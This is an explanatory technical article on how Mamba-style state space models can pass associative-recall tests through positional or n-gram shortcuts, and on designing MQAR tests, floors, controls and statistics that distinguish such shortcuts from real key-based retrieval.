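# Positional and n-gram shortcuts in state space language models, and how to tell them from real retrieval

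## What retrieval and a shortcut are in a state space model

A state space language model is a neural network that reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it updates a memory of fixed size, called the recurrent state, and uses it to predict the next token. The best-known models of this kind belong to the Mamba family, which Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023) as a less computationally demanding alternative to the Transformer, the architecture of most large language models. Because the state does not grow with the text, each new token takes the same amount of computation to process. But the model cannot recover text that the state has not kept, even if a later question depends on it.

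Retrieval tasks test that memory. The model reads a list of names and phone numbers, then a question that repeats one of the names, and has to produce the matching number. The name is called a key, the number is its value, and the two together are a pair. A model may get the number right by matching the name in the question to the name in the list, wherever the list is. Or, if the lists in its training were always in the same place, it may have learned to keep whatever appears there. Both models get full marks while the list stays in that place, but the second loses marks when the list moves.

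### How the state changes with each token

For each token, a Mamba layer computes

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

$$\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's representation of token $t$, $h_{t-1}$ and $h_t$ are the recurrent state before and after that token, and $y_t$ is the output, which goes on to the next layer. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, give the three matrices handy names: $\bar{A}_t$ is the decay, $\bar{B}_t$ the write and $C_t$ the read. (Gu and Dao's paper prints a more elaborate formula for $\bar{B}_t$. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out that the released code uses the simpler one above.)

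Most of what follows turns on $\Delta_t$, the selection gate. $A$ is negative and $\Delta_t$ is positive, so $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ lies between 0 and 1: it is the fraction of the old state that survives the step. Take $A = -1$. A gate of 3 leaves about 5% of the old state and writes the current token at three times its strength. A gate of 0.01 leaves 99% and writes the token at a hundredth. So a large $\Delta$ clears the state and records the current token, while a small $\Delta$ preserves the state and all but skips the token. A single number does both jobs, which means that heavy writing always costs the layer some of what it held. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, with a state of one number, the update reduces to a weighted average,

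$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t,$$

where $g_t$ runs from 0 (ignore the token) to 1 (forget everything else).

Earlier state space models used the same gate, write and read for every token. Mamba computes all three from the current token, and this is called "selection".

Before the state update, a short convolution mixes each token with the ones just before it. This small filter is four tokens wide by default, so it covers the current token and the previous three. Without it, the lowest layer would process a phone number with no information about the name before it, and could not store the two as a pair. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small Mamba models with different filter widths on associative recall, a task in which a series of key-value pairs precedes a single queried key. The models failed to learn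 the task at width 1, where the filter passes on only the current token, but learned it at width 2. The newest Mamba builds a similar two-token mix into the state update itself, and Lahoti and colleagues report that this, together with some added bias terms, lets it work without the separate filter.

The gate depends only on the current token's representation, as Yarden and colleagues stress, so it can respond only to information already in that representation. In the lowest layer, that information comes from the last four tokens. In higher layers, the representation also carries what the lower layers' states have gathered from all the earlier text, including some information about order. *ZetaGPT* (2026), a design that combines a state space module with attention, relies on this effect. The recurrence gives every token a trace of its position, so the model needs no explicit position signal.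 A gate in a higher layer can therefore open according to a token's position as well as its identity.

### Why attention is in a different position

Attention, the core mechanism of the Transformer, keeps a separate record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. Gu and Dao say it does not compress the context at all. Memory grows with the length of the text and computation grows with the square of that length, but every record is still available when the model reaches the question.

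A state space layer has to settle much earlier what to keep. If one writes the recurrence out in full, the contribution of an early token $j$ to the output at a later token $i$ is

$$C_i \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k \right) \bar{B}_j \, x_j .$$

From right to left, the factors are how strongly the layer wrote token $j$, how much of that write survived every token since, and how well the read at $i$ fits the write at $j$. The last factor can match a queried key to a stored one. But a question at the end of the text has no influence on the first factor and almost none on the second. If the gate was shut when the layer read the phone number, $\bar{B}_j$ is close to zero and no choice of $C_i$ can recover the number. Yarden and colleagues could push a large Mamba model to near-perfect or near-zero accuracy by scaling only the gates at the ten digits of the wanted phone number.

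So a rule learned from the training examples about what to write to the state can determine, before the question appears, whether the model will answer it correctly. If the rule is poor, the model still appears to work as long as the text resembles those examples.

### Content-based retrieval

Content-based retrieval means finding the answer by matching the queried key to the stored key, wherever the stored key stood. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) puts this in a formula. Write $\psi_s$ for the key at step $s$. The step to look back to is then

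$$\rho(s) = \max\{\, r < s : \psi_r = \psi_s \,\},$$

the most recent earlier step with the same key. Position enters only to break ties. The paper sets this against a route with a fixed positional offset, where the relevant item always lies the same number of steps back and the keys need not match anything.

If a model is retrieving, its answer must stay the same when a key-value pair is moved, and must change to the new value when the value after the key is replaced. A model that answers correctly only while the pairs stay in place has not shown retrieval. Failing these tests does not by itself reveal a shortcut, because a model with too little memory may also fail both in a long text.

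### Shortcuts, and the two that matter here

The term "shortcut" comes from work on neural networks in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from both. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and fails even on new examples of the same kind.

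Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate a shortcut with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort them and did very well on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had sorted by location. They note that at least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, number of white pixels, location) and that nothing in those pictures favours the one people have in mind. Architecture also affects which shortcuts a network can take, and they add that a convolutional network could not have taken this one.

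Gu and Dao knew of such a rule for sequence models when they designed Mamba. The classic Copying task requires a model to repeat some tokens after a fixed delay, which it can do by keeping track of time, regardless of what the tokens are. They therefore tested on Selective Copying, which places the tokens at random intervals. A plain state space model with fixed parameters reached 18.3% accuracy, while the same model with selection reached 97.0%. Selection lets a model respond to content, but whether a trained model does so depends on what its training examples reward.

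*Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Mamba often uses shortcuts instead of retrieval. The paper names two such shortcuts, based on work with MQAR (multi-query associative recall), a synthetic test with many key-value pairs and many queries.

A model that uses a positional shortcut takes the answer from the position where answers appeared in training. In experiments, a Mamba model that scored almost 100% on its training layout dropped to about 15% when the pairs appeared in other positions.

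A model uses an n-gram shortcut when it finds the answer by matching a frequent fragment or template instead of the whole key. (An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring tokens.) For example, if the keys are "red fox" and "grey owl", a model can tell them apart by the last word alone. This works until a text contains both "red fox" and "grey fox".

You et al. attribute both shortcuts to the small state and to the gate's dependence on the short convolution, which covers only neighbouring tokens. They offer this as an explanation but say the theory needs more work. It is plausible for the n-gram shortcut, since a fragment of a key fits inside a four-token window. It cannot fully explain the positional shortcut. Past the first few tokens, a four-token window looks the same at position 50 as at position 500, so the information about position has to come from the recurrence.

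### A toy example: two gate schedules

This example uses invented numbers, not results from a trained model. In a text of eight tokens, the first four are the pairs "fox 7" and "owl 4", the next three are padding, and the last is the query "owl". The right answer is 4.

The state has two slots, one for each animal. The short convolution gives the layer the name just before each number, so the layer writes the number into that animal's slot. A query about an animal reads that animal's slot. The layer writes nothing for names or padding. Let $A = -0.01$, and let the gate be either open ($\Delta = 1$) or shut ($\Delta = 0$). Each open step then keeps 99% of the old state. That loss is harmless over eight tokens, but a gate that stayed open through a thousand tokens of padding would leave less than a ten-thousandth of the state, so the gate needs a schedule that shuts it during padding.

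One schedule opens by position, at tokens 2 and 4. The other opens by content, at any number.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training layout** | fox | 7 | owl | 4 | – | – | – | owl | |
| Δ by position | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Δ by content | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Moved layout** | – | – | fox | 7 | owl | 4 | – | owl | |
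| Δ by position | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| Δ by content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

On the training layout, both schedules do the same thing. Token 2 puts 7 in the fox slot. Token 4 shrinks the 7 to 6.93 and puts 4 in the owl slot. The gate then stays shut, and the query reads 4.

If the pairs move to positions 3 to 6, the positional gate still opens at tokens 2 and 4. Token 2 is now padding, and at token 4 the gate stores the fox's 7. The gate is closed at token 6, so it does not store the owl's 4, and the query reads an empty slot. The content gate opens at tokens 4 and 6, stores both numbers and returns 4 as before.

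A gate's only input is the current token's representation, but it can still open by position because a lower layer can add a position signal to that representation. If the weighted average above receives a constant input of 1, with $g = 0.2$ throughout, the state is 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67 after the first five tokens, whatever the tokens are. Later layers can use this rising value to open a gate at chosen positions.

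The positional model in this example does match keys. On the training layout, it goes to the correct slot whether the query is "fox" or "owl". Its fault is in what it stores, so a test that only checks whether the answer changes with the queried key would not detect it. The move doesn't expose the fault on every query either. If the query had been "fox", the model would still have answered 7, because the new layout happens to overlap the old one at token 4. With both queries equally common, it would score 50% on the new layout, which someone might mistake for half-working retrieval.

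The content gate still works after this move, but "open at any number" is itself a template, so numbers in the padding would also open it. The way the layer chooses slots can also be a weakness. If the keys are "red fox" and "grey fox", with values 7 and 4, and the layer chooses the slot by the last word only, both values go into the fox slot. The slot then holds 10.93, and the layer answers neither question correctly.

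On the training layout, the two schedules have the same gate values at all eight tokens, so neither accuracy nor inspecting the gates can distinguish them. A larger test set from that layout would not help, because every added example has its pairs in the same four places. The schedules differ only when the layout changes.

This distinction lets a reader judge whether a state space model's high retrieval score comes from matching on the key or from reliance on a familiar layout or template. It also lets them judge whether a failure comes from a shortcut or some other limit, and whether a proposed repair has removed the shortcut.

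## Building a test that a shortcut cannot pass unnoticed

Most of the test cases discussed here, in which retrieval and a shortcut give different answers, come from MQAR.

### How MQAR works

A program builds each MQAR sequence from random tokens. It writes N pairs, each a key followed by its value. After the pairs, it repeats each key once, at a random position, as a query. Random padding tokens fill the remaining positions. The model reads from left to right and, at each query, has to output that key's value.

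The table shows one 16-token sequence in the three layouts that You and colleagues use. Letters are keys, digits are values and dots are padding.

| Layout | Positions 1–8 | Positions 9–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | F 7 K 4 R 9 · · | · R · · F · K · |
| Last | · · F 7 K 4 R 9 | · R · · F · K · |
| Shuffle | · F 7 K 4 · R 9 | · R · · F · K · |

In every row the right answers are 9, 7 and 4, in that order.

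The dots stand for random padding tokens, which make the task harder than it looks. If the program draws them from the same vocabulary as the keys and values, a stretch of padding can look much like a row of pairs. Position is then the best clue to what to store. In the Standard layout, a model with a small memory benefits from storing the start of the sequence and ignoring the rest until the queries come.

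Nobody designed MQAR to detect that habit. The task comes from *Zoology* (2023), which compared attention with architectures that need less compute and traced much of the gap between them to recall of things mentioned earlier in the text. MQAR asks many questions per sequence instead of one, which makes it more like ordinary prose, where names and phrases recur. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) reports that the Stanford group spent weeks adjusting the task. Putting the pairs in a fixed location is reasonable for ranking architectures by how much they can recall, but it becomes a problem when someone takes a high score as evidence of *how* a model finds its answers.

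### A working recipe

The protocol from You et al. is a sensible starting point. A "configuration" here is one combination of sequence length L and number of pairs N.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 20,000 tokens |
| Sequence length L | 64, 128, 256 and 512, mixed |
| Number of pairs N | 2N ≤ L/2, so that the pairs fit into the first half |
| Training examples | 10,000 per configuration |
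| Validation and test examples | 100 each per configuration |
| Learning rates tried | 0.003, 0.001, 0.0008, 0.0005, 0.0001 |
| Training | 30 passes over the data, no early stopping |
| Model kept | the checkpoint with the best validation score |
| Credit | only if every token of the value is right |

The 2024 preprint by You and colleagues gives different figures, with 20,000 training examples, three learning rates, and the limit on pairs written as 2^N ≤ L/2. That limit must be a misprint, because it would allow only five pairs at length 64, and the published version shows results for 16.

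The main experiments use a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, on the grounds that smaller ones struggle with MQAR. But the paper's 13.8-million-parameter model scored 98.94% on Standard, so a low-compute replication looks feasible.

Three details of the recipe need tightening. In Standard, queries can fall anywhere after the pairs, including the rest of the first half, while Last and Shuffle confine them to the second half. A switch from Standard to Last therefore moves the queries as well as the pairs. Keeping the queries in the second half throughout, as in the table of layouts, removes the difference. (Last also brings the pairs closer to the queries. A memory that merely fades with distance should find that easier, so fading cannot explain a drop there.)

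The padding can also contain a key by accident, followed by the wrong token. With 250 padding tokens and a vocabulary of 20,000, this happens to any given key in about 1% of sequences. Even a perfect matcher then has two candidate answers. The program should leave the sequence's keys out of its padding.

The paper describes its scoring in two ways. In one place, a pair counts as correct when the model gets its whole value right. In another, a case counts as correct only if all its pairs are right. A new test should state which rule it uses, because the results can differ widely. A model that answers 99% of queries correctly, with independent errors, gets every query right in 85% of sequences with 16 pairs and in only 53% with 64. Judging by the printed scores, at least one experiment in the paper appears to have been scored per query. In a test on texts of about 4,000 tokens, Mamba scored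 73.12% with 16 pairs, which matches 117 right answers out of 160, the number of queries in ten sequences. The scores for every other setting from 2 to 256 pairs fit the same pattern.

### What a model can score without retrieving

A raw accuracy means little without a floor, the score that a named strategy reaches without retrieving. A blind guess from the whole vocabulary, which is right 1 time in 20,000, sets the floor far too low, because a model soon learns that the answer is one of the values it has just read. Guessing among those N values gives an accuracy of 1/N, which is 25% with four pairs, 6.25% with 16 and less than 1% with 128. An accuracy of 20% is therefore worse than guessing with four pairs but far better than guessing with 128.

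When a test mixes configurations, the floor depends on how the score is averaged. If half the sequences have 4 pairs and half have 64, guessing scores 13.3% when the two halves count equally, but 2.9% when every query counts equally, because most of the queries come from the long lists.

When several keys can share a value, a wrong pick sometimes turns out right. With V possible values, guessing among the values in the context gives

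$$\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{1}{V}.$$

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026), a preliminary study that has not been peer reviewed, states floors for every task. In one task, the model reads four pairs, then a run of distractors, then a query. Chance is 1/54, or about 0.019. In a harder version, the distractors include decoy pairs that reuse the same four keys, and the right answer is the value from the original pair. The study lists a second floor for this version, about 0.26 (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/54 = 0.264), for a model that outputs a random token from the original pairs' value positions. A model could therefore score 0.25, about thirteen times chance, by learning only where the original pairs are, without matching any keys.

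Even a carefully stated floor can be too low. For their version of MQAR, with 32 pairs and 26 possible values, Boesch and Wee give 0.068 as the score of the best strategy that ignores the pairing, which matches the formula. But 32 draws from 26 values must produce repeats. The most common value typically appears about four times, so a model that always outputs it would score roughly 0.12. The study's one-layer attention models scored between 0.11 and 0.17 at every number of pairs, even though a control showed that they were not using the pairings. Its weakest recurrent model scored 0.151 with 32 pairs, which is more than twice 0.068 but only about 0.03 above 0.12. It is therefore worth also measuring the floor by training a model known to be unable to do the task. In You and colleagues' version, the vocabulary is so large that repeats are rare, so 1/N is close enough to the true floor.

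### How much 100 examples can tell

If a model has true accuracy p and the test has n independent examples, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 examples and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the usual 95% range runs from about 40% to 60%. The range is about 6 points either way at 90% accuracy and about 7 at 15%. When two models are compared, both scores have error, so near 50% they must differ by about 14 points before the gap is clearly more than chance. A score of 100 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of 97%.

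These figures apply to one configuration if each sequence counts as one example. Scoring each query separately reduces the error, since 100 sequences with 16 pairs contain 1,600 queries, but by less than that number suggests. The queries in a sequence share one layout and one recurrent state, so a model that fails to store a stretch of text will miss many of them together. Resampling whole sequences instead of single queries accounts for this when estimating the error. Sampling error could explain a difference of a few points within one configuration, but not a fall from nearly 100% to about 15% in the averages that You and colleagues report, because averaging over many configurations also shrinks the error.

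There is little reason to accept this uncertainty, because synthetic sequences take almost no effort to generate and testing on 10,000 of them reduces the standard error to at most half a percentage point.

### When the unseen layout is the old one

The Standard layout puts the pairs at positions 1 to 2N, and Last puts them in the final 2N positions of the first half. If 2N = L/2, the pairs fill the first half and leave no room to scatter them, so Standard, Last and Shuffle are all the same layout. The test then contains sequences labelled "moved" whose pairs are still in their standard positions.

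Partial overlap is possible too. Let c = 4N/L be the share of the first half that the pairs fill. The share of Last's pairs that stand where Standard's pairs stood is then 2 − 1/c, or zero if that is negative. In Shuffle the share is about c on average. For sequences of 128 tokens:

| Pairs | Share of first half filled | Guessing floor | Last pairs in old positions | Shuffle pairs in old positions |
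|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |
| 16 | 50% | 6.3% | 0% | 50% |
| 24 | 75% | 4.2% | 67% | 75% |
| 32 | 100% | 3.1% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are also floors. They give the score of a model that stores only positions 1 to 2N and matches keys perfectly among them. With 16 pairs, such a model would get half of the Shuffle queries right. Comparing that 50% with the 6.3% guessing floor would be quite misleading about what the model can do.

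You and colleagues give the limit on N but do not list the values they used, so this hypothetical example assumes that at each of the four lengths, N runs through 4, 8, 16 and so on up to L/4. That makes 18 configurations. In four of them the pairs fill the first half, so they cannot move. Suppose a model has learned the Standard layout perfectly and scores zero whenever the pairs move. On the Last test it would score 22% if the configurations count equally, and 52% if the queries do, because these four configurations have the most queries at their respective lengths. Someone could easily read that 52% as partial generalisation, even though the model answered no queries correctly on a layout that was new to it.

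The overlap between Standard and Last inflates Mamba's score on Last, so it doesn't undermine the paper's main claim. In You et al., Mamba scored 99.72% on Standard and 15.44% on Last. It must have been almost perfect on any configuration where the two coincide, so if both tests used the same mix, those configurations make up at most about 16% of each test. Removing them could only lower the 15.44%.

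The paper mentions the overlap in an appendix to explain why a model trained on Last does relatively well on Standard, where it scored 82.64%. By the same calculation, identical layouts can directly account for only about 16 of those percentage points, so most of the score needs another explanation. For example, training on a few full sequences may have taught the model to handle pairs at the start in general.

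The training mix in *Memory by Design* (2026), which compares several recurrent architectures, shows how easily the problem arises. It has 100,000 sequences with L = 64 and N = 4, plus 20,000 at each of (L, N) = (128, 8), (256, 16), (256, 32) and (256, 64). Only the (256, 64) setting fills the first half of the sequence, and it makes up 11% of the sequences but 46% of the queries. The paper was not testing layouts. It reports each setting separately, which would expose the problem at once, whereas pooling all the queries would hide it.

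For Last, keeping N at or below L/8 rules out any overlap with Standard at the same length and number of pairs, but positions can still overlap across lengths. If the training data include 128 pairs at length 512, pairs have appeared at every position from 1 to 256, which includes every position Last uses at any of the four lengths. The Last test then differs from training only in having padding before the first pair. A test of new positions requires that no pairs appear at those positions anywhere in the training mix.

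In Standard, keys are always at odd positions and values at even ones. The same is true in Last, because its pairs start an even number of places later. A rule such as "store each even token with the one before it" would therefore still work in Last, but it fails when the pairs are shifted by an odd number of places.

### Controls

A low score on a moved layout is only informative if the task was possible. The simplest check is to train an attention model on the same sequences. You and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of attention-based language models: trained on Standard, it scored about 94% on both Last and Shuffle. So the training data do not force a model into the shortcut, and the moved sequences contain enough information to answer. (The paper prints identical scores on these two tests for a 133-million and a 160-million-parameter Pythia, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

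The attention model needs to be capable of the task. Boesch and Wee explain that attention needs two layers for this kind of recall, one to tie the value to its key and another to look it up, while a recurrent model needs only one, because it can write the pair into its state. Giving both models a single layer would therefore have made attention look incapable of the task. The attention model's position encoding also matters. In the same study, an attention model with a learned code for each absolute position failed in all seven runs in which the training layout varied. Versions with rotary encoding, which depends only on the distance between tokens, could learn the task, though not in every run.

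Attention's success shows only that some architecture can do the task. To test whether Mamba can, one trains the same Mamba model on the moved layout. You and colleagues' model reached 99.35% on Last after training on Last, so it can learn that layout. On Shuffle, it reached only 80.98% after training on Shuffle. A Standard-trained model's score on Shuffle should therefore be compared with 81%, since some of its errors may reflect difficulty that training on Shuffle does not remove.

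Keys and values must be fresh in every sequence, or a model could memorise that F goes with 7. You et al. used different random seeds for each setting and data split, which they say ensures that no pair appears in both training and test. Different seeds make repeats rare but don't rule them out. Under the hypothetical mix above, training would contain 4.6 million pairs out of at most 400 million possible ones, so about one test pair in a hundred would also appear in training by chance. These repeats do no harm as long as each key has also appeared with many other values. A separate, harsher test uses *tokens* that never served as keys or values in training. Boesch and Wee report that larger models that had solved recall on their training tokens fell to chance on held-out ones. It is best to run the two tests separately, because a model can match familiar keys properly and still fail on unfamiliar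 tokens.

Boesch and Wee also use what they call a rebinding control. They reassign the values in a test sequence so that every key has a new one, then count how often the model still gives the old value. For a model that reads the pairings, this score should fall to its floor. If it stays as high as ordinary accuracy, the model was picking out values without regard to their keys. The positional model in the earlier toy example would pass this control, so the control has to be run alongside the moved layout.

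Results can also vary by chance between training runs. You and colleagues used a single random seed, 42, for their main results and repeated only the smallest model with several seeds. They report 17.45 ± 0.013 on Last for that model but do not state the unit of the 0.013. If it is in percentage points, the runs were almost identical, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that Mamba's training is "highly unstable". If it is a fraction, it means 1.3 percentage points, which is easier to believe.

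Results from only a few seeds can mislead. In one of Boesch and Wee's comparisons, three seeds per model suggested a gap of 0.32 between two designs, but with 20 seeds the gap was 0.04, well within chance. On some of their tasks a run either solves the problem or stays near the floor, so they report the share of runs that succeed as well as the mean. If three runs in ten would learn to retrieve, an experiment with three seeds would have no successful runs about a third of the time, compared with 3% of the time for ten seeds. Ten seeds on a small model are probably better evidence of whether an architecture tends towards a shortcut than one seed on a large model.

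The moved layouts should not be used to make any choices during training or model selection. The learning rate and the checkpoint should be chosen using validation data in the training layout, as in You and colleagues' protocol. If someone picks the checkpoint that does best on Last, Last becomes part of the training procedure, and a good score there no longer measures performance on an unseen layout.

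## Testing for a positional shortcut by moving the answer

A model that matches keys should do about as well when the pairs are moved. To test this, You et al. trained three copies of Mamba-130M, one each on the Standard, Last and Shuffle layouts, and tested each copy on all three. They did the same with Pythia-160M, an attention model, as a control. The scores are percentages.

| Tested on | Model | Trained on Standard | Trained on Last | Trained on Shuffle |
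|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Mamba | 99.72 | 82.64 | 90.80 |
| | Pythia | 99.98 | 99.04 | 98.80 |
| **Last** | Mamba | 15.44 | 99.35 | 78.09 |
| | Pythia | 93.75 | 99.96 | 99.39 |
| **Shuffle** | Mamba | 22.37 | 54.08 | 80.98 |
| | Pythia | 94.31 | 99.36 | 99.60 |

### Reading the table row by row

Comparing scores along the Shuffle row keeps the test fixed and changes only the training. In that row, Mamba scores 59 points lower when trained on Standard than when trained on Shuffle. The first column shows a larger drop of 77 points, from 99.72 on Standard to 22.37 on Shuffle. But that comparison also changes the test, and Shuffle is harder even for the Mamba trained on it.

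The clearest result is in the Last row, where training on Standard instead of Last lowers Mamba's score by 84 points and Pythia's by 6. The two Mamba models differ only in their training, so the 84-point gap must come from what they learned.

The Standard row is the least useful of the three for finding a shortcut, because every Mamba model scores above 80 on it. The model trained on Shuffle even scores higher on Standard than on Shuffle. Testing only with pairs at the start of the text would make all three models look fairly good.

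A single ratio helps when the tests differ in difficulty:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{moved}} - F}{S_{\text{home}} - F}.$$

$S_{\text{moved}}$ is the score of a model trained on a different layout from the test's, $S_{\text{home}}$ is the score on the same test of a model trained on the test's layout, and $F$ is the floor. The paper does not list its full mix of settings, so 5% stands in for $F$ here, the score below which You and colleagues count a model as having failed. The Standard-trained Mamba then keeps 11% of the attainable score on Last and 23% on Shuffle, while Pythia keeps 93% and 94%. Mamba's true figures are probably lower, because some "moved" pairs are in their old positions.

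Pythia, an attention model, is also somewhat sensitive to position. Its error rate on Last is 0.04% after training on Last and 6.25% after training on Standard. Rotary encoding also gives Pythia an advantage, so an attention model with absolute position codes, like the one that failed for Boesch and Wee, might do worse.

### Why training on Last does less damage

Mamba transfers much better from Last to Standard than from Standard to Last. It scores 82.64 on Standard after training on Last, but only 15.44 on Last after training on Standard. The Last-trained model also does much better on Shuffle, scoring 54.08 against 22.37 for the Standard-trained model. In a 2024 preprint, You et al. noted the difference on Shuffle and suggested that Mamba might tend to memorise the start of a sequence. They dropped this remark from the published version.

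Overlap between the layouts can explain only a small part of the 82.64. Another possible reason, which the paper does not consider, is that position predicts where the pairs are much better in Standard than in Last. In Standard, the pairs always begin at token 1. In Last, they end at token 32, 64, 128 or 256, depending on the length of the sequence, and where they begin also depends on the number of pairs. Mamba reads from left to right, so its input up to token 30 doesn't show whether the sequence will end at 64 or 512. Tokens 25 to 32 hold pairs in a short sequence but padding in a long one with few pairs. Since no fixed list of positions identifies what to store, training on Last favors learning a broader rule more than training on Standard does.

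This would be easy to check by training on Last with a fixed length and number of pairs, so that the pairs are always in the same place. If the explanation is right, the resulting model should do about as badly on Standard as the Standard-trained model does on Last.

The broader rule still has limits, since the Last-trained model drops to 54.08 on Shuffle, 27 points below the model trained on Shuffle. The pairs form an unbroken run in both Standard and Last, whereas Shuffle puts padding between them. A model could have learned to rely on an unbroken run of pairs, wherever it begins. The three layouts cannot separate that from a dependence on location, because Shuffle changes location and spacing together. Two more layouts would separate the two: an unbroken run that starts at a random point, and pairs near the start with a little padding between them.

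### Finding out how a moved answer gets lost

At least two faults in the Standard-trained model could explain its 15% score on Last. Its gates may open only at the start of the sequence, so the pairs never enter the state. Or the gates may still be open when the pairs arrive, but padding has already filled the state. The second fault is plausible because Standard sequences never have padding before the pairs, and random padding can look just like the pairs.

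Replacing the leading padding with one repeated filler token would help tell these two causes apart. If the model still fails, the more likely cause is that its gates shut too early. If it recovers, the model was probably storing the padding as if it were pairs and losing the real pairs among it. The filler should be a token the model has already learned to ignore, since an unfamiliar one could cause other errors.

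The wrong answers are also worth recording. If the model outputs a token from where the pairs used to be, that suggests a positional rule. If it outputs the value of another pair in the list, that suggests it stored the right part of the text but failed to match the key. Scoring each position separately also helps, as *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) does with 50 sequences per queried position. An average of 50% could mean that the model answers half the queries correctly at every position, or all of them in one half of the list and none in the other.

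### Giving one key four values

You et al. also built a test in which matching the key does not determine a single answer. They divide the first half of the sequence into four equal regions and put the same key in each region with a different value. The key reappears in the second half as the query. In a 64-token sequence, for example, "F 7" could be somewhere in tokens 1 to 8, "F 4" in tokens 9 to 16, "F 9" in tokens 17 to 24 and "F 2" in tokens 25 to 32. All four values match the query F, so the value the model outputs shows which region its answer comes from when key matching cannot distinguish between them.

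Mamba mostly returned the value from the first region after training on Standard, and from the fourth after training on Last. The first region is the first 25% of the sequence according to the main text, but a quarter of the first half, or an eighth of the whole sequence, according to the appendix.

The useful measure in this test is how the answers divide among the regions, not accuracy, because You and colleagues count any of the four values as correct. A model without a preference would take about 25% of its answers from each region. With 100 sequences, the standard error on a share of 25% is 4.3 percentage points, so a region's lead could be noise unless its share reaches roughly 34%. A replication should also report how often the model returns none of the four values, and should specify the layout more fully than the paper does. The test sequences contain 8, 16 or 32 pairs, but You and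 colleagues don't say whether a region holds several copies of one key or one copy of several keys.

The Last-trained model's preference is weak evidence by itself. A good retriever might return the most recent match, and a state that fades with time favours recent values anyway. The Standard-trained model's preference for the first value is harder to explain, because if the model wrote all four values to the state with equal strength, the latest would have faded least. To favour the first, the model must either write less strongly after the opening stretch or detect that it has already stored the key.

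Boesch and Wee tested recurrent models on a task with decoy pairs that reuse the original keys. One of ten left-to-right models learned to return the original value reliably, and this took two layers. But they trained those models on sequences where later pairs with the same key were wrong. Standard MQAR never gives a key two values, so it doesn't reward this skill, and gates that open less after the start are the simpler explanation.

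The test is convincing because the two Mamba models preferred different regions, depending on their training layout. If the architecture had a fixed way of breaking ties, both models would have preferred the same region.

A model that favors one position among identical keys may still use the key when only one matches, so the identical-key test shows only the direction of the bias. The scores on moved layouts show that position overrides matching.

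A related test, the duplicate-key task of *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026), has a right answer. The queried key occurs twice and the model must return the later value, so "a3b7a9c1?a" has the answer 9. Two companion tasks use the same symbols and answer format. One queries a key that occurs only once, and the other asks for the digit a given number of places from the end. Comparing the three tasks separates matching keys from using position. But a model trained on the duplicate-key task learns which match to take, which would hide the habit that the identical-key test is meant to expose. To expose that habit, the model has to be tested after ordinary training, with no practice on repeated keys.

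### How precise the scores are

An appendix of the paper repeats Mamba's scores in a table that compares the original model with a modified one. The three scores on a model's own layout match exactly, but the four cross-layout scores that appear in both places differ.

| Trained on | Tested on | Main table | Appendix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Standard | 82.64 | 82.99 | +0.35 |
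| Last | Shuffle | 54.08 | 50.24 | −3.84 |
| Shuffle | Standard | 90.80 | 95.41 | +4.61 |
| Shuffle | Last | 78.09 | 87.49 | +9.40 |

You and colleagues do not comment on this 9.4-point difference. A different training run, checkpoint or mix of test sequences is a more likely explanation than chance. They test 100 sequences for every combination of length and number of pairs, or 1,000 in all, so the difference would be more than five standard errors. If each score came from only 100 independent sequences, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone could produce it.

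Whatever the cause, the second decimal in these cross-layout scores isn't meaningful, and differences of less than about ten points need a repeat run. One comparison reverses between the main table and the appendix. In the main table, the Shuffle-trained model does slightly worse on Last (78.09) than on Shuffle (80.98), but in the appendix it does better on Last (87.49).

This does not change the main finding. The appendix does not repeat the Standard-trained model's scores on moved layouts, but adding ten points to 15.44 would still leave it about 74 points below the model trained on Last. The smallest Mamba also scored low on both moved layouts across several seeds, averaging 20.79 on Shuffle.

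### Larger models

The published paper adds runs at three other sizes, all trained on Standard.

| Parameters | Tested on Standard | Tested on Last | Tested on Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 million | 98.94 | 17.48 | 20.81 |
| 130 million | 99.72 | 15.44 | 22.37 |
| 370 million | 99.94 | 18.66 | 23.62 |
| 1.4 billion | 99.64 | 21.21 | 26.73 |

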